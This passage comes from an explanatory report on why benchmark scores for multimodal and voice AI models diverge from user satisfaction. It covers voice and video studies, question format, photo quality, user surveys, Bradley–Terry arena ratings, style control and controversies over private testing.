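where the first sum runs over the six systems and the second over the 100 weights. A larger α pulls the weights closer to zero. Gan and colleagues chose α from nine values between 0.0001 and 10,000, by testing each value on systems left out from among the six.

The problem is in step 4, where six of the seven predictions in each correlation are for systems whose ratings were already used to fit the regression. A method that memorised those six ratings and guessed their average for the seventh system would use no information about that system. It would still get an average correlation of 0.91 on the HUMANS ratings, higher than the 0.85 for the ordinary benchmark score.

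Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol inflates the figures, but argue that it is still fair for comparing sets of items. In a much better test, reported in their appendix, they fitted the weights on five systems, predicted the other two, and checked whether the predictions ranked those two correctly. They did this for all 21 possible pairs.

| Items | Without learned weights | With learned weights |
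|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| 100 selected items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |

The reweighted set of 100 items performs best, but its advantage over the unweighted full benchmark is about one and a half pairs of systems out of 21, and the pairs aren't independent because each system appears in six of them. Reweighting made the random items perform worse, so the method can learn weights that don't carry over to new systems. Reweighting may well offer a small improvement, but a correlation of 0.98 is unrealistic for a new model. The released weights use the ratings of all seven systems, so a proper test would need ratings of other systems.

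### Votes from people's own voice chats

Both studies used paid participants in the United States. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected votes during conversations that people were already having on ChatLab, a chat platform run by the company Scale. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the user got replies from two models and chose between them. When the replies were spoken, the user's current model switched to a new voice so that the user couldn't recognise it, and both voices had the same gender. About a third of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

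GPT Realtime 1.5 did well on a benchmark of multi-turn spoken conversation and on function calling, but ranked last among six models that reply in speech. Users blamed mishearing for 51% of its losses. One user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and got information about risk management. The model also answered around 20% of non-English prompts in English. Gan and colleagues had concluded that speech recognition is largely solved because HUMANS contained few complaints about it, but they had recruited only native English speakers.

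The votes also suggest that TalkArena's use of written replies affected its ranking of models. GPT-4o Audio was roughly level with Qwen 3 Omni when users read the replies, with scores of 1019 and 1000. When users listened, GPT-4o Audio led by 1059 to 1000. Rich formatting, such as headings and lists, strongly affected votes on written replies but only weakly affected votes on spoken ones.

Poor content also accounted for a larger share of failures later in conversations: 43% when the comparison came on the eleventh turn or later, compared with 23% when it came on the first. A single-turn study like TalkArena would miss most of that difference.

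### Live calls in 2026

More recent data cover many more systems and suggest that the benchmarks predict user satisfaction less well. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) combined three speech benchmarks into an index, and GPT-Realtime-2 ranked first at its high reasoning setting. Two months later the company launched a user test (*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena*, 2026), and by September the same model ranked seventh of 21 on the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*.

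In this arena, paid participants call two anonymous systems with the same task and then must choose the call they preferred. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives the example of booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time is taken. For tasks like this one, AI judges also check whether the system made the correct booking.

By November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed both arena scores and benchmark results for 25 systems. The table gives Spearman's rho between the arena scores and each other measure.

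| Measure | Systems | Rho with users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken reasoning questions) | 25 | 0.07 |
| Full Duplex Bench (pauses, turn-taking, interruptions) | 21 | −0.11 |
| τ-Voice (customer service calls with a simulated caller) | 22 | 0.19 |
| Faster first reply | 25 | 0.18 |
| Task success in the arena's own calls | 25 | 0.42 |

With 25 systems, the 95% interval for the correlation between Big Bench Audio and arena scores runs from about −0.33 to 0.45, which leaves room for a moderate relationship but not a strong one. The benchmark scores range from 59.0% to 99.2%, so saturation doesn't explain the result. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has the highest Big Bench Audio score of the 25 and the lowest arena score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal reasoning setting, has the highest arena score but only 71.3% on the benchmark.

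The content of the test is a more likely reason. Big Bench Audio asks models to count the fruits in a list or decide whether an argument is valid, which callers don't need a dentist's receptionist to do. The users' favourite also has the lowest score of the 21 systems on Full Duplex Bench, which should be more relevant because it tests whether a model waits through a pause and copes with interruptions. Perhaps most systems now handle turn-taking well enough that users vote based on other qualities. In the calls that Artificial Analysis reviewed, the preferred systems tended to reply quickly, sound more natural and produce fewer audio glitches, which fits the complaints in HUMANS. According to the announcement, preference also generally rises as replies get faster, but that relationship is weak in the November data.

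Task success is the best predictor in the table, but its interval is also wide, from about 0.03 to 0.70. It was measured on the same calls that users judged, so a buyer couldn't know it without running a user study. Artificial Analysis has since added both task success and users' votes to its index, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Any correlation between the current index and users' preferences would therefore be partly circular.

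### Live video

The evidence on spoken conversation about live video is still qualitative. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Yap and Guo (2025) observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's voice and video mode for tasks such as finding objects and recognising landmarks in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. The system gave useful guidance and answers when the scene was static, but it didn't provide the running description that participants needed when things around them were moving.

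Eight people using one system can't show whether a benchmark predicts satisfaction, but they did run into a problem that a question-and-answer test would miss. In such a test, the model always responds to a question, while someone walking down a street may need to hear about an obstacle before thinking to ask.

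## Why do benchmark scores and user experience differ?

Benchmark scores and user experience can differ because people ask for things that benchmarks leave out, their questions and photos are messier than test items, they judge a whole product and not just the model, and a score can rise without the model becoming more useful. The evidence is strongest for question format and messy inputs, because researchers can change one of these and keep the rest of the test the same.

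### What people ask for

Chou and colleagues looked for common topics in 50,000 English conversations from VisionArena. They used software to group similar conversations and had GPT-4o summarise each group. Many people wanted help with maths or code, asked what a painting or place was, or had a table to analyse. Others wanted a joke explained or a story written.

Existing benchmarks cover a good part of what people use multimodal models for. MMMU has exam questions and diagrams, and DocVQA tests the reading of documents. Captions, jokes and stories are harder to cover.

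Models failed least on the requests that benchmarks didn't cover. Users voted "both bad" in 31% of homework battles, 29% of coding battles and 21% of battles that involved reading text, but in only 14% of creative writing battles and 11% of captioning battles. So benchmarks covered the most common failures of 2024 fairly well but missed much of what makes one acceptable caption better than another. Wrong homework answers may also be easier to notice than wrong captions, which could explain part of the difference in votes. VisionArena's users seem to work mostly in science and technology, and Chou and colleagues say that medical questions and visual assistance are underrepresented.

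*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) compares common uses of text-only assistants with the benchmarks that AI companies report. Miller and Tang started with work tasks from a survey of 18,000 Danish workers and grouped the ones that ChatGPT could speed up most into six kinds of use. They then checked these six against more than four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had already matched to work tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks made up just over half of the prompts.

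| Use | Share of prompts in the top 100 tasks | Closest benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None widely adopted |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing category |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR, FACTS Grounding |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None widely adopted |

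The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. Reviewing work, such as checking a report for tone and clarity, is the biggest gap, but 58.9% probably overstates it. Miller and Tang count fixing errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench do test fixing software errors. Programmers may also send more prompts than other users. The same gap probably exists for images, for example when someone photographs a draft poster and asks how to improve it, but Miller and Tang looked only at text.

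### Choosing an answer or writing one

Most leading video benchmarks give the model five possible answers to choose from, which people rarely do. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) removed the options from six of these benchmarks and left the videos and questions unchanged. Two AI judges scored Gemini 3.6 Flash's free answers against the answer key, and an answer counted as correct if the judge gave it at least 80 out of 100. Another model then picked the option closest to each free answer. In a separate test, the researchers kept the options and removed the video. The table gives the percentage correct.

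| Benchmark | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Video, no options (two judges) | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2, 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6, 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8, 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 64.2, 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 65.6, 64.5 | 69.8 |
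| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 43.6, 38.0 | 49.3 |

Scores fell on every benchmark when the multiple-choice options were removed, and by far the most on EgoSchema. Much of the EgoSchema drop seems to come from incomplete or loosely worded answers, since 74% of the free answers were still closest to the right option. Someone who only wanted the gist might have been happy with many of them. On Video-MME v2, matching free answers to the closest option recovered much less of the drop, so the options probably helped the model find the answer.

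Piercy and colleagues also tested systems that search a video in several steps. When these systems got the options only after searching, they scored at most 3.4 points below their ordinary multiple-choice results. The options therefore help mainly when the system answers and have little effect on the search.

Some of the multiple-choice score doesn't depend on the video. Gemini got 47.6% on EgoSchema without it, and a simple rule based only on the wording of the questions and options, with no model, got 29.7%. On average across the six benchmarks, Gemini kept 29% of its lead over chance when the video was missing.

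Image benchmarks have a similar weakness, as MMMU showed. *MMGist* (2026) removed poor questions from a large pool, and the average score for expert knowledge fell from 72.9% to 40.3%. But some of the removed questions were just too easy for current models, and removing easy questions automatically lowers the score.

### Vague questions and poor photos

For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with images in Korean online communities, and paired each with a rewritten version that spelled out what the person meant. One person had taken down a hook and asked how to remove "this". In the rewritten version, "this" became the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hanger.

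An AI judge scored the answers against a checklist for each question. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewrites, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web for the original questions raised its score by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the rewrites.

The rewrites also put details from the image into words, so vagueness doesn't account for all of that gain. One changed "those 3 baby dragons" to baby dragons in a particular quest in the game Genshin Impact, so the model no longer had to recognise the game. GPT-5 Nano may have gained more partly because it is worse at recognising things in images. A good assistant could also respond to a vague question by asking which part the person meant, but that reply would have met few of the items on the scoring checklist.

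Experiments on documents can better isolate the effect of image quality. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) gave one model the same tasks as digital files and as simulated scans. The model scored 0.825 on the digital files and 0.756 on the simulated scans. On a separate set of real scans, it got only 17.6% of the answers right. Those documents were dirtier and much longer, so image quality can't explain the whole difference, but the simulation clearly made scanned documents look easier than they are.

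Phone photos can increase errors even more. *DocPTBench* (2025) reports that Dolphin, a specialised document reader, had an error score of 20.5 on digital originals of English documents and 57.5 on photographs of them. Flattening the photographed pages with software reduced the score to 27.3, so most of the added error came from bent or tilted pages.

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model correctly identified 98% of the products in clear photos, 75% in photos with blur, poor framing, rotation or other flaws, and 69% in photos with several flaws. The flawed photos were not altered copies of the clear ones, so differences between the products may explain some of the gap. For example, cans with rounded labels were harder to identify. Still, the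 flaws were real, and many of the 86 blind and low-vision people in the accompanying survey said taking a good photo was the hardest part of using these tools.

There is less evidence about follow-up questions. In VisionArena, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked tenth of 17 models overall but eighth in conversations with more than one turn, while Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked seventh overall but ninth in those conversations. Longer conversations may cover different topics from single-turn ones, so the follow-ups didn't necessarily cause the differences in rank.

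### The product around the model

Users also judge the app, its price and its rules. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. It received 388 responses, but the comparisons between assistants come from a second wave of 237 people, 108 of whom didn't finish. Nearly 80% of respondents used an assistant daily, and software developers were the largest group. Respondents gave each assistant they had used in the past six months a rating from 1 to 5.

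Users rated Claude 3.80 on average, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both 3.78. Awan and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark differences between leading models matter little to users, but they didn't compare the ratings with any benchmark scores. Only 45 people rated Claude, so its true average could be about a third of a point above or below ChatGPT's.

People's reasons for using each assistant differed more. ChatGPT's users rated its interface as more important (4.06 out of 5) than its answer quality (3.55), while Claude's users rated answer quality (3.80) above the interface (3.47). DeepSeek's users gave the most weight to recommendations from other people (4.02), and 93% of them used the free version. Grok's users cared most about its content policy (3.69), yet their satisfaction with Grok was a middling 3.50.

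Price affects which product people use, but perhaps not how much they like it. Only 43.5% of the 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%. Paying users rated ChatGPT 3.87 and free users 3.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Unreliability was the most common frustration. Of 170 comments, 22% mentioned invented facts or sources, 15% excessive content filtering, 10% lost context, 9% usage limits and 8% slow replies. Invented facts are a model fault that benchmarks can test for, so the survey doesn't show that capability has stopped mattering.

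However, people's ratings of ChatGPT differed by which assistant they had used first, which is very hard to explain by capability. The 100 people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while the 39 who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between the best- and worst-rated assistants in the survey. Habit is one possible reason, but people who start with another assistant may also have different needs.

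The survey had no separate ratings for image tasks, but people send photos through the same apps, with the same prices and limits. In spoken conversation, the voice is also part of the product, as the complaints about robotic speech showed.

People who run open models themselves have other problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Seventeen of the models were multimodal. For those, about 20% of the topics concerned getting the model to run and 11% concerned documentation.

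Only 12 of the 662 threads were about benchmark scores, and in about half of those, people had trouble reproducing a published result. One user scored 20.2 when testing the vision-language model Fuyu-8B on OKVQA, a benchmark of image questions that require outside knowledge, and asked the developers for their script. A different prompt or scoring rule could cause such a mismatch without any dishonesty. Half a dozen threads are too few to estimate how often scores fail to reproduce, but they show that some users can't get the advertised performance by following the instructions they have.

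### Higher scores without more useful models

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test questions, so the model may have memorised the answers. These questions can come from user chats. Chou and colleagues found 47 close matches to MMMU questions and 23 to MMMU-Pro questions in the VisionArena conversations, so a developer who trained on those conversations would be training on part of the test. The matches do not show that scores are inflated, and any effect on MMMU scores would probably be tiny, since 47 questions are only 0.4% of the benchmark and memorising all of them would add at most about 0.4 points.

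Tuning to a test's format is easier to document. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on exam questions with images, in six languages. In the multiple-choice part, the system calculates how likely each of several models is to produce each letter from A to E next, combines the results and submits the best-scoring letter, without ever writing an answer. The entry came third with 71.1% accuracy.

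The method is legitimate, and it avoids marking a model down when it gets the answer right but adds an explanation that the scoring program can't handle. But that doesn't help a student who photographs an exercise without answer options and wants to understand it. The team had to use a different method for the part of the competition with short written answers.

Training for user preference can lower a benchmark score. Chou and colleagues trained a model on arena conversations, and it scored 56.9 on WildVision-Bench, compared with 47.2 for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. On MMMU, however, it scored 43.0%, compared with 50.7% for Meta's version. Some of the MMMU gap may come from differences in the test set-up. Some of the WildVision-Bench gain may also come from tuning to the test, because its questions come from a similar arena.

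### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks still have the advantage of being cheap and quick. Chou and colleagues note that a new model needs days or weeks of voting to get a stable ranking in an arena, and a developer can't wait that long for every trial version.

Multiple-choice tests also give repeatable scores. When Piercy and colleagues scored the same answers three times, the results typically varied by only 0.03 percentage points. Free-form answers are harder to score consistently, and switching from one AI judge to the other changed some results by as much as 11.9 points. This consistency is a good reason to keep some multiple-choice tests despite their faults.

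Fixed questions also help researchers diagnose errors. A user who gets a bad answer often can't tell whether the error came from processing the photo, interpreting the question or a lack of knowledge. Researchers can find out by rerunning the same items with a different photo or wording. Garg and colleagues, for example, could tell developers which photo flaws caused the most problems for each model.

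Benchmarks can also test things that users cannot judge. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind participants noticed only half of an object recogniser's mistakes with common foods, even after repeated attempts. Chou and colleagues themselves see arena votes as complementing tests of correctness, not replacing them.

That argument only works if the answer key is right. Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, and corrected 20.5% of its answers. Rerunning the original version wouldn't have revealed the errors, because it would have marked the same right answers wrong every time.

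## What does a side-by-side vote measure?

A side-by-side vote records which of two replies one person preferred just after reading them. With enough votes, an arena can rank models quite consistently, but the ranking is only relative. Reply length, the mix of voters and the way companies choose which models to enter all affect it. Some of the best public data on image votes are the 30,000 battles in VisionArena, a dataset Chou and colleagues took from the arena in 2024, when it had only just added images. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reported 17,429 votes in the first two weeks after image support launched in June.

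### One vote, from upload to ranking

One user gave the arena a transit map and asked which line connects Trolskaholm to Solköping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Bullet line and GPT-4o the Midnight line. Chou and colleagues list the question among those that the leading models got wrong. Suppose these two replies meet in a battle:

1. The user uploads the map and types the question. Software checks both for sexual, hateful or violent content and ends the conversation if it finds any.
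2. Because the first message includes an image, the site picks two vision-language models at random. It shows their replies side by side as A and B, without names.
3. The user can send more messages or vote straight away, for A, B, a tie or "both bad".
4. The site reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from before this point count towards the ranking. The site then draws two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat.
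5. A program adds the vote to all the others and recalculates every model's score.

A user who traces the lines on the map would vote "both bad", but one who doesn't might pick whichever reply sounds more certain, and their votes would count equally.

In VisionArena, Chou and colleagues counted 9,513 votes for A, 9,489 for B, 5,202 ties and 5,796 votes of "both bad", so 37% of the battles had no winner. The nearly equal totals for A and B suggest that the side a reply appeared on had little effect on the vote.

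### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a strength β and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Arenas publish the strengths on a larger scale, on which one unit of β is about 174 points. With R for the published score, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

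A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, because 10^−0.25 is 0.56 and 1/1.56 is 0.64. A 39-point lead gives a 56% chance, because 10^−0.0975 is 0.80 and 1/1.80 is 0.56.

The fitting program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It does this by minimising the average penalty per vote, which is −ln P, where P is the probability the scores gave to the outcome. GPT-4o scored 1202 in VisionArena and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1181, so GPT-4o had a 53% chance of beating Claude. A vote for GPT-4o therefore has a penalty of 0.63, and a vote for Claude has a penalty of 0.76. Claude took part in 6,743 battles, so one more win would raise its score by only about 0.06 points.

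A win rate is easier to explain than a Bradley–Terry rating, but it depends on which opponents a model faced. GPT-4o won 78% of its decided battles, averaged over its opponents, and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro won 75%. But GPT-4o's average includes the four lowest-rated models, which Gemini never faced. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the difference in opponents and rates Gemini slightly higher, at 1210 to GPT-4o's 1202. Gemini also won 53% of the decided battles between the two.

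Ties make the predicted win rates look low. GPT-4o's 128-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash predicts a 68% win rate, but it won 76% of the battles that had a winner. The prediction is probably lower because the program counts a tie as half a win for each side. If 37% of these battles were ties, as in the whole dataset, counting them this way lowers 76% to 66%, which is close to the prediction. So a "64% chance of winning" probably means 64% with ties split equally, and the better model wins a higher share of the battles that have a winner.

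A single strength score also can't show what a model is good and bad at. InternVL2, an open model, ranked ninth of 17 overall, but seventh for captions and eleventh for homework. Separate rankings by type of request show these differences, although each is based on fewer votes.

Some researchers would prefer another rating system. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results when some models had been compared more often than others. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were evenly distributed, and could make a new model look stronger than it was. Elo, the chess system, depended heavily on its settings.

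Arena reasonably prefers Bradley–Terry, which fits scores to all the votes together, to Elo, which updates them after every vote. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) shows that scores updated vote by vote never settle, whereas scores fitted to the whole batch converge on the true values if such values exist. Vote-by-vote updating can, however, adapt when voters or questions change. The Michigan concern about new models applies under either method and is a good reason to distrust a high score in a model's first week.

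### The top ten in November 2026

The table applies the formula to Arena's text ranking for 9 to 15 November, as reported by IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The last column is the leader's expected win rate against each model.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | – |
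| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 51% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 52% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 53% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 53% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 54% |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 54% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 54% |

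Kimi K3, in twentieth place, was 39 points behind the leader, so users would choose the leader over it only about 56% of the time.

The intervals show how much the scores might change with a different sample of votes. For VisionArena, Chou and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of battles at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitted the scores again. They did this 100 times and measured how much each score varied. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so Argon, with nearly five times as many votes as Carbon, has an interval about half as wide.

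Arena turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No model's whole interval lies above that, and only Argon and Muse Wonder reach above 1516, so Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third. Claude Fable 5's best possible rank is third, and its worst is tenth or lower.

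Carbon's score in Arena's own ranking rose by only one point over the following week. This is mildly reassuring about new models, but it is a single case.

The top ten models were slightly further apart in LMArena's image ranking of 13 March 2026. Their scores ranged from 1288 ± 8 for Google's leading model to 1245 ± 10 for one from Moonshot. With that gap, the Google model would still be expected to beat the Moonshot model only 56% of the time.

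### Do voters agree with experts?

Arena voters agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other. Chou and colleagues had four PhD students serve as experts and judge a sample of English VisionArena battles, five for each pair of models. On 100 battles that three of the students judged, voters and experts chose the same winner 72% of the time, excluding ties, while experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

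Two people choosing between A and B at random would agree half the time, so 72% agreement is well above chance but far from perfect. The five-point difference between users and experts could easily be noise, because probably only about 60 of the 100 battles had a winner.

Individual disagreements matter less in a ranking because many of them cancel out. When Chou and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the experts' 516 judgements, the resulting ranking correlated with the one from users' votes (Spearman's rho = 0.87). But the experts, like the users, were giving their own preferences rather than checking answers against a key. If both groups like the same fluent mistakes, they will agree, and those mistakes will still raise a model's score.

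### Style control

Disagreements between voters average out, but a taste that most voters share does not. If most people favour longer replies, more votes will only measure that tendency more precisely. Style control tries to separate it from the model's strength by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here z contains the differences between the two replies in features such as length, bold text, lists and headings. The program estimates the coefficients γ and the models' strengths from the same votes. A positive coefficient for length means that longer replies win more often than the models' strengths would predict.

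Chou and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect in VisionArena. The table shows what each coefficient means when two models are equally strong and one reply is one unit longer. The units are normalised differences, so they do not correspond to a fixed number of words.

| Type of request | Length coefficient | Longer reply wins | Equivalent lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.46 | 61% | 80 |
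| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% | 63 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 57% | 52 |
| All requests | 0.27 | 57% | 47 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% | 33 |

Formatting mattered much less. Across all requests, the coefficient was 0.05 for bold text and about zero for lists and headings. Chou and colleagues also tested the number of named people, places and things in a reply, which had a coefficient of 0.13 overall and 0.25 when the user had asked what something in the image was.

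When both captions are accurate, as they often are, the voter has little besides style to go on.

Style control lowered the ranks of InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 in most categories and raised those of Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM. Chou and colleagues suspect that some developers train their models to write long or nicely formatted replies because voters like them. They add that this isn't necessarily bad.

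The controlled score might not be the right one for measuring user experience. A longer caption may contain details the user wanted, in which case controlling for length also removes some real quality. TalkArena's users often gave detail as the reason for their choice. The controlled score is better for comparing models' capabilities, while the raw score is closer to how much people will like the responses they receive. Neither score removes the effects of flattery or false confidence, because those are not among the controlled features.

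### Votes from ordinary chats

Most arena votes used to come from people who had chosen to compare two models. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, where a user talks to one model they chose, into battles between two random models.

The new votes were biased in two ways. Users favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat. For example, someone who had been talking to a Claude model would be more likely to choose another Claude model, even without seeing its name.

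Arena corrects for both biases in the same way as for style, by adding features to the Bradley–Terry model. The equation could be written like this:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z + δ·d + κ·s)

The feature d is 1 if the battle came from a direct chat and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the advantage of being on the left. If δ were 0.1, the left-hand reply would win 52.5% of direct-chat battles between equal models, and the program would count the extra 2.5 percentage points as an effect of position instead of raising a model's score. The feature s is 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier replies, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

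A single κ works if the biases are about the same for every model. If Claude users are more attached to Claude's style than Gemini users are to Gemini's, it will correct too little for one company and too much for the other. Some of the advantage may also be real. A reply that fits the rest of the conversation can be more pleasant to read, which would benefit a user who stays with one company's product.

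The change makes the votes more like ordinary use, but votes from direct-chat battles can't show that both replies were bad. Arena discards the battles that the user skips, so every direct-chat vote it keeps is for A or B.

### Who votes, and how long they chat

People choose to visit an arena, so its voters are not a random sample of users. Chou and colleagues think that most of VisionArena's voters lived in North America, Europe or East Asia. About 62% of the battles were in English. The 30,000 votes came from 14,031 people, or about two votes each. Different groups of voters can also prefer different models, and a single ranking does not show those differences.

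Arena answers that its community is diverse and global, and that evaluation should reflect everyday experience as well as expert opinion. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A sample this large makes random error small, but it doesn't correct for the absence of people who would never visit a site for comparing models.

The interactions are also short. In VisionArena, 86% of the battles ended after one message from the user, and the average was 1.3 messages. At the time, a user could upload only one image per conversation. A vote after one message can't show whether a model can still use the photo ten messages later or correct a mistake when the user points it out. The battles from direct chats should help because they start with an existing conversation, but the vote still concerns the latest replies. For longer tasks, Arena has launched Agent Arena,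 which also uses behaviour such as retries and file downloads.

### Private testing and Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the arena favoured a few large companies, which could test several unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. A company that sees more of the questions can train its models to answer them the way voters like.

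Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if the variants are all equally good. If a company tests 27 identical variants and each score has a 95% interval of ±10 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, which is as large as the gap between third and eighth place in the November text ranking.

Arena defends private testing in its FAQ, saying that companies test many variants before a release anyway, and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which one they choose. A model joins the ranking only if the company releases it and it meets Arena's policy.

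That is a fair defence of using votes to choose a model, but it doesn't deal with the lucky score. A simple remedy would be to rank each released model only on votes cast after its release. Arena can do this kind of recalculation, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in several rankings, including images, using only votes since the start of that month.

The Llama 4 episode was worse, because users voted on a different model from the one they could download. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second. In a statement reproduced in *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"* (Willison, 2025), LMArena then said that Meta had customised this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles, changed its policy and added the public version to the ranking, where it placed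 32nd.

People who voted for the experimental version of Llama 4 probably did like its replies, and the ranking reflected that. But a developer who downloaded the public version could learn very little from the score about how much people would like it. The size of the drop between the two versions also shows how much tuning for votes can raise a model's ranking.

Arena now has a financial interest in its relationship with the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate, and that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. This doesn't show that paying customers get better scores. Outsiders can check part of the process because Arena publishes some of its votes and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public, but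 they can't check the private tests in the same way.

### Whether either reply was any good

Bradley–Terry scores describe only the differences between models. If every score went up by 100 points, the predicted win rates would stay the same, so a score of 1500 doesn't mean users are satisfied.

"Both bad" votes, which made up 19% of the votes in VisionArena, do give some information about quality. But the formula can't lower both models' scores at once. If Arena published each model's share of "both bad" votes next to its score, readers would know much more about whether people found the replies acceptable. Even then, a user who didn't notice the mistake on the map wouldn't vote "both bad".

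The vote also comes too early to show whether a reply helped. The person with the transit map votes before setting off, and may find out only once aboard that the Midnight line doesn't go to Solköping.

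## Whose experience does an average ranking describe?

An average ranking describes the preferences of the people who voted, with the most weight on those who voted most often. Older people, speakers of other languages or any particular user might choose differently. The best evidence on these differences comes from text-only assistants, and there is much less evidence on speech and images.

### HUMAINE: a ranking from recruited users

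Arena voters are self-selected. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow instead recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in text conversations. Their study, HUMAINE, had 22 groups of participants, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

Participants picked their own topic and had to send at least three messages. Every message went to both models at once, because separate conversations could diverge too far to compare. This makes the conversations somewhat less realistic. If one model replies with a question about which city the user lives in and the other has already suggested a restaurant, the answer "Leeds" fits only the first conversation.

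Participants then chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

A rating system called TrueSkill chose the models for each battle adaptively. It estimated each model's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate, then picked pairs whose results were hardest to predict, since a battle between the best and worst models would have added little information. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, and people could take part in more than one.

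Petrova and colleagues analysed all the votes together, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

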